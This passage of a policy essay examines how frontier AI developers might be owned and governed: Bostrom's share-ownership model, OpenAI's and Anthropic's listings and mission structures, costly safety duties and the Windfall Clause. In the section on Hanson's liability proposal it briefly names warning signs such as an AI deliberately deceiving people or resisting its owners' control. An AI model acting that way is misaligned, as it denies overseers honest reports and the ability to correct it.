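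The model also relies on property law, which Bostrom thinks may be more dependable than international agreements. Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War to continue their nuclear cooperation afterwards. Congress ended it in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later statute. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation. Bostrom admits that this protection has sometimes failed, as when Japanese Americans lost property during their wartime internment.

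When a company develops AI, both the company and the government could stop something dangerous, whereas a national project would need only its government's approval. Bostrom also expects more openness from a company than from a secret government programme. For example, Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only when he became president, although he had been vice-president.

#### Why it might be fairer

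Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of people own equal amounts and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a national project that they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make it more equal than ownership of the national project.

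The difference is small and easy to reverse. If the American project gave just 5 per cent of its gains to everyone in the world equally, its coefficient would fall to 0.95 × 0.958 = 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range for shares. He could reply that governments would tax AGI Corp's profits and spend some of the revenue on people without shares. Both comparisons would then depend on how much governments redistribute, and the form of ownership would matter less than it first appears. The estimate for shares also covers all companies, while founders and early investors own unusually large parts of the leading AI developers.

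#### Replies to Bostrom

One objection is that poor people own few shares. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities, religious organisations and national funds could buy shares for them. Somebody would still have to pay for those shares, though, and most of the gain goes to people who bought early rather than to those who pay the full market price.

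In the discussion of the paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to a plan that would legitimise huge fortunes for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made the world less safe. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom answered that it would be wrong to confiscate the money of people who had followed the existing rules, but he would accept higher taxes on extreme gains, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion.

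Other readers worried about control. One argued that companies tend to favour the people who direct them, and that the builders of a superintelligence could make it serve themselves at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives abuse their positions too. But in his own example, voting power can far exceed ownership. The most powerful shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all of the most powerful kind, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

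States would also keep a great deal of power. The host government could restrict exports of the best AI and would collect most of the tax. One reader doubted that the United States could still make credible promises, and Bostrom replied that foreigners continue to buy American assets in large amounts. Another doubted that the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that weak property rights make the model less likely to come about there but no less desirable. That distinction is fair, but feasibility is one of his main reasons for preferring the model.

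### OpenAI's version

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman published a plan for the company alongside the announcement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A listing would bring OpenAI closer to Bostrom's model, since ordinary investors could then buy its shares directly.

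In their plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue that a future in which many people hold power is safer than one in which a few companies or governments do. OpenAI's goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". People would use it for whatever they chose, such as starting a business or understanding a medical bill.

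Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison supports their point that a technology does the most good once ordinary people have it, but it fits the commercial case poorly because private utilities found most farms too expensive to connect. Only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity in the early 1930s, and most got it after the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives.

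Wide use of AI also doesn't by itself give people power over it. If a personal AGI ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could still raise the price, change how the AGI behaves or withdraw it. Shareholders and regulators could restrain the company, but as users, people could only switch to a rival, which is a real check while several rivals exist.

OpenAI does not expect sales alone to spread the benefits. In April 2026, it published a list of policies it believes are necessary for advanced AI to benefit everyone (Nusca, 2026). Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety requires it.

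### The limits that defenders accept

Few defenders of commercial development think markets can handle everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are an incomplete measure of welfare because they leave out externalities such as lost expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. They also mention digital addiction, which shows that people may value a product that harms them. Bostrom leaves externalities mainly to governments, which could ban harmful uses or pay companies for beneficial ones.

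The commercial case is strongest when there are many developers, because low prices depend on several companies having similar models. But a company with close rivals may feel unable to pause for safety tests in case the others overtake it. Bostrom suggests that a single company would have more freedom to slow down, but it could also charge monopoly prices and would hold far more power. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology should therefore want many developers, while someone who fears a misaligned superintelligence may want only one.

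Some harms would also be too large for any company to pay for, as in the example of the developer that could cover only $100 billion of a $5 trillion accident. One reader of Bostrom's paper cited Robin Hanson's proposal to charge companies heavily for smaller accidents that resemble the start of a catastrophe. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would set, with F above 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm, such as the AI deliberately deceiving people or resisting its owners' control.

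For instance, if H and M were both $10 million, F was 3 and four warning signs were present, the company would owe $20 million × 3⁴, or $1.62 billion. A developer would then have a financial reason to prevent such accidents while it could still pay for them. The method works only if small accidents come before a large one and investigators recognise the warning signs.

Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI starts to improve very rapidly. He suggests that officials might then have to monitor the company continuously from inside, or that the government might become a partner in running it. Investors would need extra assurances, since a government that close to the company could more easily take it over.

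## The case for companies bound to a mission, and what the mission asks of them

Defenders of commercial development leave externalities mainly to governments, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did not want to rely on that. In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with power to elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic argued at the time that AI was advancing too fast for laws and social norms to keep up. In the meantime, a company whose product could harm outsiders would have to restrain itself, and its founders would have to make sure it was able to do so.

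### Why a cautious company would build dangerous technology

The argument begins with the claim that somebody will build advanced AI whether or not any particular company takes part. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, as quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

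The premise was easy to accept for a startup in 2021, when larger companies were already training big models. It is harder to accept for a company worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The premise is also about whether advanced AI arrives, not when, and a company that can't prevent it may still bring it forward by a year.

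The next claim is that a company must be at the frontier to have influence. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of the principles behind its mission, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Part of the reason is research, since some faults may appear only in very capable models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and Anthropic says that its safety research depends on building frontier models. Anthropic also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer, and thinks it can do so only if it is technically and commercially viable.

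The point about research is a better argument for having access to frontier models than for owning them. Outside researchers could do much of the same work if developers gave them access. But only the developer can decide to act on what they find, and officials tend to listen to the companies that build the technology. Companies do not always use that influence to push for stricter rules. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53.

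Staying at the frontier takes far more money than the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors committed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The company's stock market listing alone raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors who put in that much money expect a return, so the company has to sell products.

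Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success agree in most daily decisions, and it does not expect the trustees to interfere with ordinary commercial strategy. It worries about extreme events, in which a company might, for example, have to choose between reaching the market first and checking a model for catastrophic risks. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares. Anthropic thinks this arrangement serves the public less well as externalities grow, and that AI's externalities could be larger than any before. It proposes a company that behaves like any other most of the time but puts its mission first when the mission and commercial success seriously conflict.

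The argument is partly defensive, but it also rests on the benefits AI could bring. In their 2026 letter to investors, the founders of Anthropic write that AI could speed up science and economic growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if people manage it well. Someone who expects benefits of that size has a reason to take part even if rivals would eventually produce them too.

If a mission is meant to restrain a company only on rare occasions, the company can follow it for years without anyone learning whether it would give up much money for it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test would come if public benefit became costly.

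### What the duties would cost

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, and the wider debate about them, suggest six duties for a company that takes broad benefit seriously. Each would require the company to give something up, and outsiders could check some of them much more easily than others.

| Duty | Cost to the company | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or withhold a profitable model | Lost sales, and customers who move to a rival | Directors and staff; outside evaluators if they see the test results before release |
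| Stop competing with a safer project that is ahead, and assist it | Most of what its investors paid for | Anyone could see it stop, but only the two developers would know whether the time had come |
| Refuse uses that concentrate power | Government and corporate contracts | Staff on those contracts; legislators or auditors with access to secret ones |
| Share safety research | The cost of the research and any advantage it gives | Readers can judge what it publishes, but only insiders know what it holds back |
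| Let outsiders check and overrule managers | Control, and possibly a lower share price | Anyone can read the published rules; a court can enforce them if someone entitled to sue does so |
| Share the gains | Part of the owners' wealth | Auditors and securities regulators, for gifts the company makes itself |

#### Delaying a model

Of these choices, the one developers face most often is whether to delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how Anthropic decides. Before each release, a team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then postpone the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether the risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument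 that the model adds little to the risks other developers create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

This exception matters because a company with close rivals can nearly always argue that its rivals would create the danger anyway. A developer that accepted this argument at every release would never have to delay one. Anthropic justifies its own existence in much the same way.

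Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI risk, thinks a promise to pause needs someone with the authority to order the pause, money to pay for it and consequences for managers who ignore it. He suggests that boards ask their finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If we assume, for illustration, that a delay cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion. By Mowshowitz's count the company had $131 billion on hand even before its listing, so it could survive many such delays. It would lose more from customers who left for good and from computing capacity it had already agreed to pay for.

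#### Stopping to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter contains the most demanding promise any frontier developer has made. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

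The promise would work by giving the leading developer less reason to hurry. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead if it spent those months on testing. If that rival instead stops competing and lends it staff and computers, the developer can keep testing until the next rival catches up.

But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and few companies would conclude that a competitor deserved to win. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first, so each company had grounds to think the other should stop. The Charter gave no outsider the right to invoke OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and an agreement between the two companies might have broken antitrust law.

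OpenAI has since dropped this promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. His argument counts against the old promise, which would have combined two leading developers into one. Dropping the promise also frees OpenAI from an obligation that could have cost its investors nearly everything.

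#### Limiting power and sharing knowledge

The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The company would have to decide what "unduly" means, sometimes against the wishes of a government that buys from it and regulates it. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it had kept the commitment, because the most important contracts are likely to be secret. In the same sentence, OpenAI promises to use its own influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit. A developer that refused to help a president amass power but gained as much for its own chief executive would violate the spirit of the commitment.

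Sharing safety research is cheaper. In the earlier example of a $10 million test that would save each of 20 developers $2 million, a company acting on its mission would pay for the test and publish it, losing $8 million but saving the others $38 million. Sharing is harder when the research also makes products better, as some does because customers want models that follow instructions, or when it could help people misuse a model. In 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, but to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important.

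#### Outside checks and shared gains

Only one of these duties, giving outsiders the power to overrule managers, helps to enforce the others. Its value depends on who can go to court. Sharma notes that ordinary shareholders can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust only if they have together held at least 10 per cent of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Based on Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, that stake would probably be worth more than $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the terms, but members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit, have no such right.

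Giving money is the easiest of these duties to check. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would have been worth about $88 billion at the end of its first day of trading. Its founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But such pledges conflict much less with the pursuit of profit than the other duties do, because a more profitable company has more to give.

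### Preparing to give up profit

A company that had never discussed such decisions would probably handle them badly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists ways to prepare for them in *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes. He discloses that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of Karnofsky's advice concerns ordinary safety work. Companies should put good researchers on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), protect their models from theft better than commercial customers would require, and help write standards for deciding when a model is too dangerous. He also thinks that, in general, "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better", because excitement draws money to careless developers before anyone is ready.

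A company should also prepare for choices that sacrifice profit. It should give the final say to people who care about humanity's interests, and make sure the law lets them act on that concern. It should consider in advance when it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would tell if it thought it had built a dangerous one, and what it would do with AI that could replace most human workers. It can practise on smaller questions, such as whether to publish a discovery. It should choose employees and investors who will accept costly decisions, and warn them that such decisions may come. Karnofsky would not want to run a company that was withholding a lucrative model while angry employees asked about the value of their shares.

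A listed company can no longer choose its investors, so it has to rely on warning them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz read the same document and found only brief mentions of existential risk. He thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company. If he is right, shareholders may feel misled when safety requires a costly decision, which would make that decision harder.

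Karnofsky thinks that companies should also say publicly how they would handle hard cases, but that these commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody can foresee the future in enough detail. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival shows the drawback of nonbinding commitments. The promise might have made the right choice more likely while it lasted, but the company was free to withdraw it as AGI came closer.

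When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky asks whether a wish to "commercialize successfully" would justify it equally well. Making a model that avoids insulting its users, for example, is also good business, so it is little evidence of the company's commitment to its mission. He is also doubtful about making AI as widely available as possible, because future systems may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This view conflicts with OpenAI's current plan to give everyone a personal AGI.

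He accepts that a careful company must still raise money, hire well and build leading models, and compares this to walking a tightrope. He gives little guidance in his list on how to tell when the company has lost its balance between caution and these demands.

### Why founders adopt unusual structures

Most startups design their legal structure to attract money and talent. OpenAI and Anthropic also designed theirs to protect decisions from investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) calls this "aligned structuring", which means dividing control and income among founders, investors and other stakeholders so that decisions follow the public interest rather than profit. Such a company can depart from normal practice in three ways. It can give control to people with no financial stake, as OpenAI did with its nonprofit parent and Anthropic with its trust. It can cap what investors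 earn, as OpenAI did until its restructuring. Or it can choose a less common legal form, such as a public benefit corporation.

Founders adopt these structures because they expect the usual ones to push them towards profit. Karnofsky, for example, worries that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a dangerous but profitable model. Weiss thinks this fear is largely overstated, because directors already have wide discretion except when a company is up for sale, and investors who sue startups harm their own reputations.

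Weiss is even more sceptical about control by outsiders. Formal power counts for little if someone else supplies the money, computers or knowledge that the company needs. Trustees with good motives may give in to an investor if the company would otherwise fail. They also know less about the technology than the founders do, and a director from outside can overlook a danger that an insider would have noticed.

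Caps on profit have a different flaw. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a product or to win a customer for their own services, and a cap on returns does not limit those benefits. A cap may even make investors less patient. Extra safety work can lower profits now and raise the company's value much later, but an investor who has nearly reached the cap would bear the cost and receive little of the gain.

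Weiss also argues that unusual structures put off investors and employees, and that only a few elite startups can still attract enough of both. Anthropic is clearly one of them, since its trust did not prevent a record listing. The listing may have succeeded because investors accept a real chance that the trustees will put the mission first, or because they don't expect the trustees to do anything expensive.

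### Whether a careful entrant makes the race worse

Many people who share the founders' fears think it was a mistake to start these companies. A new developer, however careful, hires scarce researchers, attracts investment and gives its rivals another competitor to beat. It may also make building advanced AI look respectable. If the people who warn of extinction are building the technology themselves, a politician could reasonably suppose that the danger is under control or that the warnings are advertising.

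The argument for being at the frontier can also lead one group after another to start a new company. OpenAI's founders wanted a more public-spirited laboratory than a profit-seeking company would be. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, later started Safe Superintelligence, which says its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. Even if each new company is more careful than the last, it adds another developer to the race.

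Anthropic has faced this criticism from its own side. Huamani reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Two months later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

The companies' main reply is that leaving the race would not end it. A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what this reply depends on. Say the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careless developer builds AGI first and 5 per cent if a careful one does. If all the existing developers are careless, a careful entrant with a one-in-three chance of building it first lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 8.3 per cent (⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 5).

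That improvement of 1.7 percentage points has to outweigh any risk the entrant adds by making everyone hurry. If commercial pressure makes the entrant less cautious, so that the risk is 8 per cent when it wins, the improvement falls to 0.7 points, and even a slight acceleration would cancel it. If the entrant stays cautious and the careless developers follow its example, reducing their own risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the improvement grows from 1.7 to 2.3 points. This is why Anthropic emphasises a race to the top. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the founders have financial and personal reasons to choose favourable ones.

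Karnofsky thinks it best to avoid accelerating AI development, even though speed may not be entirely bad. He sees at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and much of the necessary safety work has barely started. He also mentions an argument for speed: if people develop advanced AI later, when the world has more computers, they will be able to run many more copies at once and events will move faster. Others fear that a delay would let a worse government take the lead.

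Anthropic also says it is holding back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC on the day of the listing that AI developers who had been driving at 60 miles an hour could now drive at 200, and that the company had proposed driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build models properly. That would still be faster than before. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He says that Anthropic also presents AI that helps build better AI as essential to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

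In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold positions at real sacrifice, but adds that its very good models are "not entirely a good thing". He thinks the verdict on the company depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe. If the task mainly needs competent people who care about it, a company like Anthropic at the frontier could make a great difference. If it is much harder, the company's caution will not be enough, and the models it builds will have brought the danger closer.

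## The case for promising in advance to share the profits

A mission-bound company asks outsiders to trust choices it will make later, when it may be far richer. The Windfall Clause would reduce the need for that trust by having companies sign a contract now to give away a set share of any extremely large future profits.

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe recalls that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but had done little with it because they were unsure whether company directors could legally agree to it. O'Keefe, an intern there in 2018, became lead author of the Oxford institute's full proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI was among its funders.

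### How the clause works

The proposal focuses on private companies, though any organisation trying to build or use AI that could earn such profits might sign up. A company would make a contract with a distributor, a separate body that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

A windfall means annual profits, before tax, of roughly 1 per cent or more of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues use a share of world output because a sum that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. They offer this schedule as an illustration:

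| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

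Their main example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of the company's profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, it would come to about $49 each, so the distributor would do much more good by concentrating on those who needed it most.

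Today's developers are far from owing anything. If world output is about $120 trillion, payments start at an annual profit of $120 billion, and the 20 per cent rate starts at $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is $68 billion when annualised, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not specify who the distributor would be. They want it to spend effectively, answer for its decisions, be seen as legitimate by the public and be acceptable to the companies. These aims can conflict. For example, electing its leaders would make the distributor more legitimate, but voters might not choose the most effective uses of the money. The designers would also have to decide whether to divide the money by country, by population or by need.

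### Why a promise is cheap before anyone has won

A company that will probably never earn a windfall gives up little by promising to share one. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, they value those payments at $64.9 billion in 2019, so with a 1 per cent chance of having to make them, the firm's expected cost is $649 million.

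That figure comes from multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year, whereas the cost of the clause covers all future years.

The expected cost of the promise rises steeply as a windfall becomes more likely and closer. A firm with a 50 per cent chance of owing the same payments, starting in five years, would face an expected cost of about $1.7 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider the project urgent.

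It may not be too late to make such a promise. Investors who wanted a 10 per cent return could justify Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion with steady profits of $175 billion a year. The clause would take 1 per cent of profits above 0.1 per cent of world output. With world output at $120 trillion, that would be 1 per cent of $55 billion, or $550 million a year. But if investors are paying for a small chance of far larger profits, the clause would cost them much more.

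Signing could also benefit a company straight away. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to attract researchers who care about social responsibility, and to make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax the company. They cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made huge profits mining uranium in the Belgian Congo while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of its profits.

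### Whether directors may sign

The legal worry is that directors who promise away hundreds of billions of dollars would breach their duty to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law allows such promises. Delaware companies may give to charity, and courts usually defer to directors' decisions, including decisions to make gifts meant to help the company, for instance by creating goodwill.

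The gift also has to be reasonable. Delaware courts take guidance from the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which is 10 per cent of a company's taxable income. In one case, a court approved a museum gift that one side put at 7 per cent of the company's net income and the other at more than 15 per cent. Under the illustrative schedule, a firm whose profits reached 10 per cent of world output would owe about 18 per cent of those profits, which a court might find unreasonable.

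O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a small startup, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

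This argument is persuasive for a company with little chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the chance grows. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. OpenAI and Anthropic should have an easier case than an ordinary company because they are public benefit corporations.

### How sharing could make competition safer

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that the clause could also make developers more careful. They add it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

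Each firm in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

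If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second firm would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4, and its rival's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

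Now suppose both firms have promised to give away two-thirds of the prize, and each thinks the donations are worth 75 per cent as much as keeping the money. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

- winner: ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.83
- loser: ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.67

Losing is now almost as good as winning, so the second firm has less reason to take risks to get ahead. The leader can raise its safety all the way to 1 without being overtaken. Both firms do better than in the original race, and the risk of disaster disappears.

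Bova and colleagues also consider a clause that firms sign before they know who will lead. If everyone pledges the whole prize, nobody has a reason to cut corners, and each firm can be sure of whatever the donations are worth to it. Joining pays if that is more than the firm could expect from the race. Their formulas give the following results when e is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster without the clause | Payoff each firm can expect without it |
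|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 |

With two firms, each will join only if it values the donations at 58 per cent or more of the prize, but with ten firms the threshold falls to 19 per cent. Firms join more readily when competition is more dangerous, because they lose less by giving up a race that will probably end badly.

They usually still prefer the clause to no clause after they learn who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without the clause, since it would give money away and gain no extra safety.

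These results depend on pledges much larger than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. A pledge of 10 per cent is about what the company with $5 trillion would owe, and in the two-firm example with a lead of 0.2, it raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. The model tests whether firms would want to abandon the agreement during the race, but it assumes that the winner will pay afterwards.

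### Whether a company could escape

A company with trillions of dollars at stake would look for ways to avoid paying. It might assign its profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could prevent this by counting the whole corporate group's profits. It might sell its AI to a firm that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that paying everything out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

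Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A developer that spent all its income on research and rented computers would report no profit, however powerful it became. It helps a little that the amount owed rises gradually, so a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value, which managers could not push down without angering shareholders. A company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in shares.

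Later managers may not feel bound by a promise their predecessors made when it cost almost nothing. The 1 per cent bracket is partly meant to prevent this, since years of small payments would give the company practice at paying and help prove in court that it had intended to be bound. The contract could also make the company pay the distributor's legal fees, or give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. But a firm earning several per cent of world output might be able to bribe or threaten the officials who enforce contracts, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause cannot fully guard against this.

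### Why not simply tax the profits

Governments can already tax large profits, and elected legislatures have a better claim to spend the money than a private distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree, and a shorter version of their proposal describes taxation as possibly "overall preferable" (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). The clause would not prevent a government from taxing the company, and the contract could reduce the payments the company owes if a suitable tax replaced them.

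They see two advantages in the clause. A company can sign it without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries, whereas most of the revenue from an American tax would go to Americans. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly treats the clause as a middle way, in case taxes prove too weak to deal with AI monopolies. These are good reasons to sign a clause until governments act, but it cannot replace taxes, which also reach companies that refuse to sign.

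### Why sharing profit may not change what is built

Giving money away does not make a dangerous model safe, and O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately do not address who should control advanced AI. A company might also use its generosity as an excuse to behave worse elsewhere.

The race model supports a partial reply, since firms with less to gain from winning may take fewer risks. But the clause could have the opposite effect if only the more responsible companies signed it. Investors would then get better returns from companies that hadn't signed, and might move their money there. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting companies raise money by selling new shares that are paid before the distributor's. They add that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create bad incentives.

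### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

No frontier developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap, which it has since abandoned, came closest. The main arrangements today either give a charitable body shares in the company or rely on shareholders' promises to donate theirs.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 0.025 per cent of what it owned.

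The year is a poor guide because the restructuring that gave the foundation its present holdings happened only in October. OpenAI announced at the time that the foundation would commit $25 billion, initially to health and to protecting society against risks from AI. Giving has since increased. In December, the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion.

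To meet its 5 per cent pledge, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued them at about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of 15 per cent. These additions resemble the rising rates of the Windfall Clause, except that the board can decide not to make them.

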